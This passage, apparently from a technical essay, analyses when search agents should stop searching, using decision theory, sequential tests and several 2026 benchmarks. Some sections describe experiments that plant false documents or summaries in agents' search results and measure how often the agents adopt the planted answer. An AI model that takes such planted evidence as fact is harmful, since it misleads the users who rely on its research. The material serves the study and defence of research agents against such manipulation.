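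This also assumes that the agent knows how the evidence was selected. Suppose the museum sources are tied and the agent searches for "museum open Monday confirmed". Some page will say the museum is open on Monday whether or not it is, and the search engine will put that page first. Since this result is equally likely either way, the agent's belief that the museum is open on Monday should stay at 0.5. An agent that treats the page as an ordinary independent source would raise it to 0.8.

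Under the payoffs that include declining, this mistake lowers the agent's expected score by 0.5, even though the search itself carries no penalty. When its confidence is 0.5, the agent should decline and score 0. When the search raises its confidence to 0.8, it answers and expects to score 0.4, but its real chance of being right is still 0.5, so its true expected score is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$.

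An agent could allow for a one-sided query when reading the results, but the effects of selection build up over a run. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how early evidence influences later queries, which documents the agent opens and when it stops. The final report may summarize every document accurately and still be more one-sided than the available evidence.

Other people can also select the evidence an agent sees. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents read a shared feed of true fragments and inferred a false connection between them. They accepted the false connection more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or had a judge review the case with access to the original material. A planted page is an extreme case of selection, since it reaches the agent only because someone wants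 the agent to believe it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents that looked credible. Across Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, each running on three models, one such document raised the average share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

The problem can also occur without an attacker, since searching lowered some agents' accuracy on the benchmark LiveBrowseComp. Good's theorem is still useful in such cases because if free evidence makes an agent perform worse on average, at least one of the theorem's premises has failed, and the designer can look for which one.

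### Estimating the value in practice

The museum example gave the probabilities, but a real agent has to estimate them. A language model can do this in three steps. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Value of Information* to decide when an assistant should ask its user another question.

First, the model outputs a probability for each possibility, such as each disease a patient might have. Next, it simulates the answers to a candidate question by predicting how likely a patient with each disease is to answer "yes". Weighting these predictions by the diseases' probabilities gives the overall chance of a "yes". Finally, the program adds each simulated answer to the conversation and prompts the model for its probabilities again. These numbers supply $p(x)$ and $b_x$ in the EVSI formula. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or stops asking if no net value is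 positive.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and simpler approaches. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives separately for each setting. Because a correct diagnosis was worth 10 times as much as a correct animal guess, the agent kept asking about the disease after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

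The results were weaker when questions were expensive. This table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and disease tasks:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

Under this method, the model asks only when the estimated net gain is positive, so with accurate estimates it should do no worse on average than never asking. Unless the loss in the last row was bad luck, the model's estimates of what the answers would be worth must have been too high.

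Inconsistent probabilities are one possible cause. In the museum example, the belief after a second source is 0.94 if it agrees and 0.5 if it disagrees. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to the current belief of 0.8. A language model's stated probabilities may not. If it states 0.95 and 0.65 instead, the average is about 0.85, and the formula gives the source a value of 0.05, even though the agent would say "open" either way. A harness could catch this error by comparing the average with the current belief before using the result.

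Overconfidence in the current answer makes an agent undervalue further search. An agent that reports 95% confidence puts the value of perfect information at 0.05. If it is right only 70% of the time, the true value is 0.3, and it may stop when several more searches would have been worthwhile. *DualStake* (Liang, 2026) reports severe overconfidence in deep research agents. The confidence that agents stated after their last retrieval predicted their errors better than the confidence they stated after writing the answer, which suggests asking for the number before the agent writes its answer. Liang also improved both estimates by training small Qwen models with rewards that depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

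Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases. But they checked only whether a model's confidence in its top guess matched how often that guess was right. Calculating what another search is worth requires the whole distribution, including how the model would revise it after answers it never receives.

The method has no threshold to tune, but its designer still has to set the value of a diagnosis (10) and the penalty for asking a question (0.05). Dong and colleagues also supplied the candidate questions in advance, restricted them to a fixed set of answers, and applied the same penalty to every question, although users probably find the tenth question more annoying than the first.

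A web search fits this setup less well than a question to a user. Its possible results are not a short list of answers, and the agent would also have to estimate how likely the pages are to be wrong or copied. Estimating a search's value may take more work than running it. With 5 yes-or-no questions and 15 diseases, one round needs 75 predicted answers and 10 revised distributions. That work can be worthwhile to spare a person's time, but a search often takes only a second or two.

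Fletcher and Stevenson use an estimate that takes less computation, for people who screen ranked lists of documents. They multiply the EVPI by the probability that the next document contains relevant evidence, and continue only if the product exceeds the cost of reading it. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, this generally led to better decisions, after costs, than rules that aim to find a fixed share of the relevant documents. But the product is an upper limit on the document's value, so it can be too high. In the museum example with a belief of 0.8, the product is 0.2 for a second source that is certain to be relevant, while the exact one-step value is 0.

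## Stopping rules for a sequence of searches

In the museum example, an agent that has read one source gains nothing from a second if it must answer right after reading it. If it can also read a third, the second becomes useful, because the agent can use the third as a tiebreaker if the first two disagree. Under a myopic rule, the agent considers only the next search, so it stops after the first source.

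### Looking past the next search

Suppose the first source lists the museum as open on Mondays, so the agent's belief is 0.8. It could read a second source, answer if the two agree, and read a third if they disagree. Its answer is then the one that at least two of three sources would support, and the chance that this answer is right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The agent needs the third source with probability 0.32, so the plan takes 1.32 searches on average. The plan raises the expected score by 0.096, which makes it worthwhile if the penalty per search is less than $0.096 / 1.32 \approx 0.073$. Committing to both searches in advance would give the same accuracy but would be worthwhile only if the penalty were less than 0.048. The plan uses fewer searches on average because the agent decides whether to check the third source after seeing the second. The value of being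 able to delay such a decision is called option value.

Dynamic programming takes option value into account by working backward from the last search the budget allows. Let $W_n(b)$ be the best expected score, after search costs, for an agent with belief $b$ and $n$ searches left. With none left, it has to answer, so $W_0(b) = V(b)$. Otherwise, it compares answering now with the best available query $q$, which costs $c_q$:

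$$W_n(b) = \max\left\{ V(b),\ \max_q \left[ -c_q + \sum_x p(x \mid b, q)\, W_{n-1}(b_x) \right] \right\}$$

The myopic rule uses $V(b_x)$ where this formula has $W_{n-1}(b_x)$, as if the agent had to answer after the next result.

Suppose each search costs 0.05. If the sources are tied and the agent has one search left, searching gives $0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75$, which is better than the 0.5 it can expect from answering. Now go back a step, to a belief of 0.8 with two searches left. A second source leads to a belief of 0.94 with probability 0.68 and to the tie with probability 0.32, so searching is worth

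$$0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.75 - 0.05 \approx 0.83$$

This is higher than the 0.8 from answering, so the agent should search. With the same evidence but only one search left, it should answer, so the right decision depends on how many searches remain as well as on what the agent has read.

If there is no limit on searches, the best rule in this example is to stop once one answer leads the other by a certain number of sources. The necessary lead grows as searches get cheaper:

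| Cost per search | Lead at which to stop | Accuracy | Average number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.073 to 0.3 | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| 0.023 to 0.073 | 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 0.0065 to 0.023 | 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |

The museum problem is easy to solve because a count of sources captures everything the agent has learned. On the web, an agent would have to predict the pages each query might return, its belief after reading each one, and the queries it would make next. If every search had 20 possible outcomes, ten searches would have about 10 trillion possible histories.

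Deciding whether to search takes time that the agent could use for searching. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action whose value is how much it is expected to improve the eventual choice, minus the loss caused by the delay. Calculating this value exactly can take longer than the computation itself, so they often estimated it by assuming that the program would act immediately afterward. Like the myopic rule, this estimate can undervalue computations that are useful only together. For a search agent, rereading two conflicting pages is a computation in this sense, and it draws on the same budget as a new search.

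Reading in batches is an easy way to reduce the problem. Fletcher and Stevenson tested a rule that estimates the average value of the next few documents and, if this exceeds the cost of reading one, has the reader finish the batch before deciding again. In medical reviews, where the conclusion builds up over many studies, the batch rule generally did better after costs than deciding one document at a time. In patent searches, where a single document can settle the matter, the two rules did about equally well. But when the decision-maker in a medical review was willing to act on weak evidence, reading a fixed number of documents gave the best results.

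### Wald's test

Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem during the Second World War. The US Navy compared projectile designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, and an officer objected that the better design was often obvious long before the end. Wald's solution was the sequential probability ratio test, which he set out in full in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

After each observation, the test compares how probable that observation is under the two hypotheses. For the museum, the running total after $n$ sources is

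$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{open})}{P(x_i \mid \text{closed})}$$

If a source that is right 80% of the time lists the museum as open, the agent adds $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ to the log-odds of its being open. If the source lists it as closed, the agent subtracts the same amount. The agent keeps searching while the total stays between two thresholds. For 95% confidence, starting from even odds, the thresholds are $\pm\log(0.95/0.05) \approx \pm 2.94$.

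A lead of two sources gives a total of 2.77, just short of the threshold, so the agent needs a lead of three. A contradiction cancels one earlier report. If the first two sources list the museum as open and the third lists it as closed, the lead falls to one, and the earliest the agent can stop is the fifth source instead of the third.

This rule is correct 98.5% of the time, which is above the target because the lead can only change by whole reports. It needs 4.8 sources on average. An agent that always read the same number of sources and followed the majority would need 11 to do as well. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved more generally that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, among all tests with error rates at least as low.

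Under this test, five sources that list the museum as open and four that list it as closed give the same total as a single source that lists it as open. The agent's belief that the museum is open is 0.8 in both cases, and further searching has the same value if the remaining budget is the same. The four contradictions reduce the lead, but they give the agent no other reason to keep checking.

Most people would trust the single report more than the five-to-four split, with good reason. If every source is right 80% of the time, nine sources will split five to four, in either direction, only about 8% of the time. If the sources are no better than coin flips, this happens 49% of the time. Such a split should make the agent doubt the 80% figure, but the test treats it as fixed.

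Overestimating the reliability of sources can make an agent badly overconfident. Suppose the sources are right only 60% of the time, but the agent assumes 80%. It stops at a lead of three and reports 98.5% confidence, yet it is right only 77% of the time. It reads 8.1 sources on average, compared with 4.8 if the sources were 80% reliable, but the extra reading doesn't correct its overconfidence.

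### When the agent does not know how reliable its sources are

A conflict between sources can be evidence about their reliability. Suppose the agent finds several travel blogs, and either all of them are 90% accurate or all of them are right half the time by chance. The agent considers these possibilities equally likely, and in either case the blogs make their errors independently.

Before reading anything, the agent gives the museum a 0.5 chance of being open. A blog has an overall chance of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ of being right, so reading one is worth $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.20$.

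Now suppose the first two blogs disagree. Two accurate blogs disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, while two noisy ones disagree half the time. The probability that the blogs are accurate falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.26$$

The agent's belief about the museum is back at 0.5, where it started, but the agent now trusts the blogs less. A third blog has only about a 61% chance of being right, so the value of reading it has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.11.

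The same calculation shows how much the lead leaves out:

| Blogs listing the museum as open and closed | Belief in "open" if sources are known to be 80% accurate | Probability that the blogs are accurate | Belief in "open" if their accuracy is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

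If nine blogs split five to four on a question about the museum, the agent has strong evidence that blogs are unreliable on that question and almost no evidence about the answer, so reading a tenth would be nearly useless.

A conflict can therefore be a reason to try a different kind of source. Suppose reading a blog costs 0.05, while finding the museum's notice costs 0.18 and the agent knows that such notices are right 80% of the time. If the agent looks one search ahead, a blog is at first worth 0.15 after subtracting its cost, and the notice is worth 0.12. After two blogs disagree, a third is worth only about 0.06, while the notice is still worth 0.12. The disagreement has changed which search is best, even though the agent is just as unsure about the museum as it was at the start.

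This conclusion depends on the blogs being either all accurate or all noisy. If each blog were accurate or noisy independently of the others, a disagreement between two would give no information about a third, which would still be worth 0.20. An agent should therefore ask why its sources might fail together. For example, blogs might all be unreliable about opening hours because the museum changes its hours every season.

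### Which source to open first

An agent with several kinds of source to choose from has to decide what order to search them in as well as when to stop. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem with closed boxes. Each box $i$ contains an unknown reward $x_i$ and costs $c_i$ to open. The searcher, whom Weitzman named Pandora, can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward.

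Each box has a reservation price $z_i$. This is the size of a guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. If opening takes no time, the reservation price solves

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(x_i - z_i,\, 0)\right]$$

Pandora should next open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. She can calculate each price separately because it depends only on its own box, and the calculation takes one step because it compares that box only with a sure reward. Under Weitzman's assumptions, these calculations are enough to find the best sequence.

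The best box to open first need not have the highest expected reward. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies to cut its costs. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha has an expected value of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for developing only omega. Yet the company should start with omega because its reservation price is higher (about 58.0, compared with 55.8 for alpha). A success with omega would end the search, while a poor result from alpha would leave omega still worth trying. Starting with omega rather than alpha raises the expected value only slightly, from 55.9 to 56.3.

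The rule is simple when the agent is looking for one decisive record that could be in several places. If finding the record is worth $R$ and source $i$ contains it with probability $p_i$, the source's reservation value is $R - c_i/p_i$. The agent should start with the source that has the highest ratio of probability to search cost, $p_i/c_i$. A trade archive with a 30% chance of holding the record and a cost of 1 should come before a company register with a 60% chance and a cost of 3.

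Some errors in the agent's probabilities matter more to this rule than others, because a source's reservation price depends only on how often, and by how much, the reward exceeds it. An agent that overestimates the chance of a decisive find may open the wrong source first, but misjudging how bad a poor result would be does not change the order in which it opens sources.

Several of Weitzman's assumptions don't fit conflicting evidence well. Pandora keeps one reward and ignores the rest, but an agent weighing contradictory reports has to combine them. The rule is therefore better suited to finding the best product or a decisive record than to finding a tiebreaker. It also assumes that Pandora can open every box if she wants to. If the number she can open is limited, the best order can change. For example, if the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

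The rewards must also be independent, which rules out the blogs with a shared reliability. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should favor a box whose contents reveal something about the others, but he saw no simple general rule for doing so. Adam (1999) later showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways to learn about the boxes during the search.

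Finally, Pandora must open a box before taking its reward, but a search agent can adopt a claim from a search excerpt without opening the page. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that letting the searcher take an unopened box can change both the order of inspection and the stopping rule. The searcher avoids the inspection cost but may end up with something worse than expected.

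### Handing the task to a stronger model

Some recent systems use explicit stopping rules. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies dynamic programming to a small model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through writing an answer. The trade-off between acting now and waiting for more evidence is the same as in search, although the small model does not search.

The evidence here consists of signals about whether the small model will succeed, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words. The system measures these signals at each step, and a predictor trained on earlier attempts with known outcomes uses them to estimate the probability $b$ that the finished answer will be correct.

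Let $\kappa$ be the cost of one more step by the small model, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $q$ the larger model's chance of being right. Handing over has an expected cost of $h = \gamma + (1-q)L$. The lowest expected cost from step $t$ onward, out of $T$ steps, is

$$C_T(b) = \min\{h,\ (1-b)L\}$$

$$C_t(b) = \min\{h,\ \kappa + \mathbb{E}[C_{t+1}(b')]\} \quad \text{for } t < T$$

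where $b'$ is the belief after the next step. The best policy is to hand over when the belief falls to a threshold, which can differ from step to step.

Shaikh compared this policy with simpler ones in a simulation of 40,000 questions, with up to 40 steps per question and $L = 1$, $\kappa = 0.002$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $q = 0.9$. The myopic rule in this simulation compares handing over now with finishing the answer without a later chance to hand over.

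| Policy | Accuracy | Compute cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Myopic rule | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| One constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Dynamic program | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The myopic rule handed over 62% of the questions at the first step, when it had hardly any evidence. The dynamic program waited, because one more step had little downside and might show that the small model was doing fine. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. The dynamic program handed over 40% of the questions in total, compared with 68% for the myopic rule.

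But a single well-chosen threshold did almost as well as the dynamic program, so most of the benefit came from letting evidence accumulate rather than calculating the best schedule. The scores above 90% are also unrealistic, because the simulation assumes the larger model does equally well on every question. In practice, both models tend to fail on the hard ones.

Shaikh then tested a constant threshold on real models, using 257 programming problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.3% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.9%. Of the 97 problems that the small model failed, the larger one solved only 54. With a threshold of 0.5, the system solved 74.7% of the problems. It handed 37% of them to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through an answer. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, because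 the system abandoned many bad answers early. This supports handing over in the middle of an answer, but the experiment did not test the dynamic program on real models.

Miscalibration does the most damage when the small model is confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated this by giving some of the small model's failures the same signals as its successes. When 30% of the failures had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed fewer questions to the larger model (37% instead of 47%), although just as many required it. No threshold can separate these failures from successes, since their signals look the same.

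Shaikh proved a bound for a single choice between handing over and finishing. If the threshold is set where both options have the same expected loss, miscalibration increases that loss by at most $L$ times the average gap between the estimated and the true belief, where $L$ is the loss from a wrong answer. An average gap of 0.1 therefore adds at most $0.1L$. A badly placed threshold adds further loss.

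Correlated signals cause an error much like counting repeats of one source as independent sources. This was a smaller problem in the simulation, where correlation between successive signals raised the total cost per question, including errors, from 0.153 to 0.158.

### A rule with a threshold for contradiction

In *Jev-Mem*, Jiang, Li and Li (2026) built a memory system for agents that hold long conversations, with a stopping rule that deals directly with conflicts. When a user asks about something from the past, a small, fast model controls the search through stored messages, and a separate language model writes the answer.

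After each round of retrieval, the small model gives four scores between 0 and 1. They cover whether the evidence is sufficient, whether something is missing, whether there is a contradiction, and whether another round would be useful. The search ends if

$$\text{sufficient} \ge 0.95, \quad \text{missing} < 0.15 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{contradiction} < 0.15$$

The sequence of searches also ends if the usefulness score falls below 0.15, whatever the other scores are. Fixed limits, including eight rounds and 15 seconds, can end it too.

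Suppose the scores are 0.97 for sufficiency, 0.05 for missing evidence and 0.40 for contradiction. The agent could answer, but the contradiction score prevents it from stopping because of sufficient evidence. It continues only if another round seems likely to help. The usefulness score comes from a prompt about whether more retrieval could fill a gap or resolve a conflict, so the rule can distinguish a conflict worth investigating from one that the stored messages cannot settle. HALT cannot make this distinction because it keeps the best label a fact has received.

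Jev-Mem's rule can also disagree with Wald's test. If ten messages put a meeting on Thursday and one puts it on Tuesday, Wald's test would stop the search, assuming the messages are independent and reasonably reliable. Jev-Mem may continue because of the contradiction, even if it barely affects the answer. Continuing would be wasteful if the odd message is a typing error, but sensible if it is the latest and the meeting has moved.

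The thresholds leave out the cost of another search and the cost of a wrong answer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that these costs matter even when an agent knows the exact probability that it has everything it needs. They studied agents that choose a set of tools from a ranked list before starting a task. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that its current set is sufficient. A tool with a 30% chance of completing the set is worth adding at a cost of 0.1, measured as a share of the task's value, but not at a cost of 0.4. If the chance is only 2%, the tool is not worth adding at either cost. The agent is 60% sure in all these cases, so it cannot decide whether to stop from that number alone.

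Feng and colleagues trained a stopping rule on the difference in payoff between stopping and continuing. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, it beat a rule based on predicted sufficiency in all ten combinations of tool ranking and cost setting they tested, with a statistically clear advantage in nine. Jev-Mem's usefulness score partly captures this difference in payoff because it estimates whether another round would help. However, it uses the same threshold for a trivial question as for one where a mistake would have serious consequences.

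Jiang and colleagues do not assume that the scores are calibrated probabilities, so a sufficiency score of 0.95 need not mean that the evidence is sufficient 95% of the time. If the contradiction scores are too low, the search can stop while the evidence still contains a serious conflict, and if they are too high, harmless differences keep the search going until the usefulness score drops or the search reaches a fixed limit. A usefulness score that is too low is riskier still, because it alone can end the search, even when the small model has correctly detected a contradiction.

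With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, Jev-Mem scored 0.777 on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 0.700 for the best competing system. It was also faster, at 0.93 seconds per question. Jiang and colleagues did not compare stopping rules within Jev-Mem, so these results do not show how much the contradiction threshold contributed.

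## Whether agents search longer when sources disagree

Another search can be worthwhile when sources disagree, and most harnesses let the model decide whether to run one. Researchers can test how models respond by giving an agent the same task with and without a conflicting source and comparing how much it searches.

### Measuring the added effort

Let $N_i$ be the number of searches an agent makes on task $i$. The added effort caused by a conflict is

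$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[N_i \mid \text{conflict}] - \mathbb{E}[N_i \mid \text{no conflict}]$$

The expectations average over repeated runs, because the same agent can search differently each time. The question, the budget and all the other documents have to stay the same. Otherwise, the agent might search longer only because the question was harder.

In the two experiments that come closest to measuring $\Delta_i$, it would usually have been sensible to keep checking after finding a conflict, because the agents could always find the documents that settled the matter and had far more searches available than they used. More searching is not always the right response, though. When the travel blogs disagreed, for instance, reading another one became less useful.

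### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Models could not answer questions from what they had learned in training, because the laws, companies and events in these worlds do not exist. The researchers also dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

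Each search returned ten results with a title, an excerpt and a site name, and agents could open an article in full with a separate call. They could make up to 100 rounds of calls. Their instructions were to be skeptical, since some articles might contain errors or fabrications, and to compare several sources where possible.

In the adversarial condition, the first search also returned a false article as its top result. For example, one question asks for the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on autonomous agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, 2.5 million dollars. The false article gives 8.7 million, cites a study that does not exist, and dismisses the lower figure as a mistake based on an early draft of the law.

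The results date from March 2026. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition:

| Model | Correct without the added article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 made 6.45 calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, an increase of 0.16 calls, or about 2%. Opening an article counts as a call, so the average increase was equivalent to much less than one extra page per question. The other models' averages hardly changed either.

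The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and these ratings stayed high in the adversarial condition even as accuracy fell sharply. In one run on the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

The last two rows of the table can't be used to measure the effect of a conflict. OpenAI trained o4-mini to use tools, so its score of 0.3% on questions that GPT-4o could often answer suggests a problem with the setup.

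The comparison condition also contained conflicting sources. By design, 43% of the websites had low credibility, and the generated articles on each topic already included false claims. The 0.16 calls therefore measure how agents responded to one more false article in the most prominent position, rather than how their searching differed between sources that agreed and sources that disagreed.

To check that the questions were answerable, Shah and Ozgur gave 50 of them, all from one world, to people using the same search tool. People scored 98% without the added false article and 93% with it. The sample is small, and 50 right-or-wrong answers can't produce a score of exactly 93%, so the figure must be rounded or include repeated attempts. People answered each question in both conditions, with other questions in between, so those who saw the version without the false article first may have remembered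 the answer. The test shows that careful readers could find the truth, but without a count of their searches, we can't tell whether people search longer when sources conflict.

### A false summary against scattered records

*DRNOISE*, from July 2026, has a cleaner comparison condition, because the records for each of its 100 tasks agree until the experimenters add a false document. The tasks resemble the question about the supplier with on-time deliveries. In each, two separate sets of records lead to the correct answer, and the added document is a short summary that gives a wrong one.

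Every search returned excerpts from five documents, and the limit was 100 rounds. The benchmark measures deference, which means adopting the planted answer on a task that the agent gets right without it. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Correct without the summary | Correct with it | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
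| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped the least only because it could rarely solve the tasks to begin with. In a different harness, MiroFlow, GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 22%.

The search counts come from a single run of GPT-5.4 in each condition. The model averaged 7.1 searches without the false summary and 4.5 with it, a drop of 2.6. In all 100 runs with the summary, it retrieved both the summary and at least one record supporting the correct answer, but the number of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 without the summary to 16 with it.

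In this run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the summary and 12 with it. It switched to the planted answer on 68 of the 81 tasks. It also gave the planted answer on all 19 tasks that it had failed without the summary.

Agents often deferred to the false summary even when it did not look official. Deference was about the same when the experimenters presented the summary as an audit report (82.7%) as when they presented it as a trade-press review (84.0%). It fell to 54.3% when they presented it as a hedged post on an anonymous forum.

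### What made GPT-5.4 check more carefully

The experimenters then changed the instructions or the available evidence, always with the false summary present:

| Change | Correct out of 100 | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General advice to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 | 69.1% |
| Advice to check summaries against individual records | 67 | 19.8% |
| A requirement to cite at least two individual records | 64 | 21.0% |
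| A report stating the correct answer replaces one set of records | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied at once, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

General advice helped a little, and specific advice helped much more. But both specific prompts warn the model about a summary that states an answer directly, which is the form the false document takes, so a user who does not know what kind of error to expect could not write them. *DRNOISE* does not report search counts for these prompts, so the improvement could have come from longer searches, better queries or a different way of weighing the same documents.

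The final row is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict once it had all the records. Given the full records, it solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it. Since it failed only 9 with the summary, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had earlier switched to the planted answer.

Premature stopping may not have caused all 59 failures, because when the records were supplied, the model also didn't have to choose queries or combine excerpts from several rounds. An agent that searched longer with poor queries might still have missed the records it needed.

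### Why a larger budget may not help

The simple model of early stopping described earlier assumed that every search makes progress. *DRNOISE* also proves a more general bound for agents whose searches sometimes find nothing useful. Suppose that refuting a false answer takes $m$ stages of checking. Before each search, the agent stops with probability at most $s$. If it continues, the search completes at least one stage with probability at least $p$. With no limit on searches, the probability that it finds a refutation before stopping is at least

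$$\left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s + (1-s)p}\right)^m$$

Suppose an agent must complete three stages. In each round, it has a 20% chance of stopping and, if it continues, a 60% chance of completing the current stage. It therefore completes the stage with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, or makes no progress and tries again with probability 0.32. Its chance of completing a stage before it stops is $0.48/0.68 \approx 0.71$, so its chance of completing all three is $(0.48/0.68)^3 \approx 0.35$.

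A larger budget gives the agent more chances to recover from unsuccessful searches, but this quickly stops helping:

| Search limit | Guaranteed chance of finding a refutation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 35% |
| None | 35% |

In this example, persistence matters more than search quality. Reducing the chance of stopping from 20% to 5% would raise the unlimited figure to 78%, while increasing each search's chance of progress from 60% to 90% would raise it only to 48%.

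The 35% is a minimum for agents that meet these conditions. An agent that stops exactly 20% of the time and completes one stage in exactly 60% of its searches would only reach that minimum. The formula covers only finding the refutation, and an agent that finds it can still give the false answer. The benchmark doesn't estimate $s$ or $p$ for any real model, so the bound cannot predict GPT-5.4's score.

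### When half the results are false

In both experiments so far, a single false document offered an easy answer. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) created a more persistent problem by replacing the search engine with a simulator, in which another model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote one new document for each query. The researchers controlled how often these documents were relevant, factually correct and from a source that looked trustworthy.

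The 50% factuality condition is the closest to a conflict between sources. In it, each document was equally likely to be correct or to contain severe errors. The correct documents drew on the same underlying evidence, while the false ones did not share a common account, so an agent that searched repeatedly could look for claims that recurred.

The study, from July 2026, tested 12 systems on 400 questions with a limit of 100 calls. The table shows how runs ended at 50% factuality for OpenAI's two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

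| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Ran out of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, low | 54.5% | 28.5% | 17.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 66.5% | 22.0% | 10.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, high | 67.0% | 14.2% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 55.0% | 18.8% | 26.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium | 68.2% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 40.8% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 53.0% |

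Going from low to medium effort helped both models. At high effort, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers, and 89% of the answers it gave were right, up from 80% at medium effort. But it used up its 100 calls on more than half the questions. This happened on 32% of the questions even when every document was reliable, so conflict was only part of the reason.

These models searched more as the documents got worse, especially at higher effort. Rousseau and colleagues also combined the amount of text processed and the number of searches in each run into one measure of resource use. For GPT-5-mini at medium effort, this measure rose by 58% when document quality fell from 100% to 50%. It did not change for AutoRefine, a small open-weight agent trained with reinforcement learning.

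This increase in calls is an imperfect measure of added effort under conflict. It averages over conditions in which half the documents were irrelevant, false or from a source that looked unreliable. Irrelevant documents leave information missing, so the agent has reason to search again even when no sources conflict. The 100-call limit also hides some of the increase at high effort, because runs that had already reached it could not get longer.

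The kind of false document may help explain the difference from *DRNOISE*. An agent can accept a single false summary immediately. In the simulator, each search returns only one document, and another search may return a new error that contradicts the first, which makes it harder for the agent to settle on a false answer.

Accuracy in this test is not always a sign of careful checking, because a model can resist false evidence by remembering the answer, without comparing any sources. Half the questions came from HotpotQA, whose answers models often know from training. GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 60% of these questions right even when every document was false, and 66% right with no search tool. On the other half, from BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy with only false documents was close to zero for all the systems.

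### More reasoning about messy results

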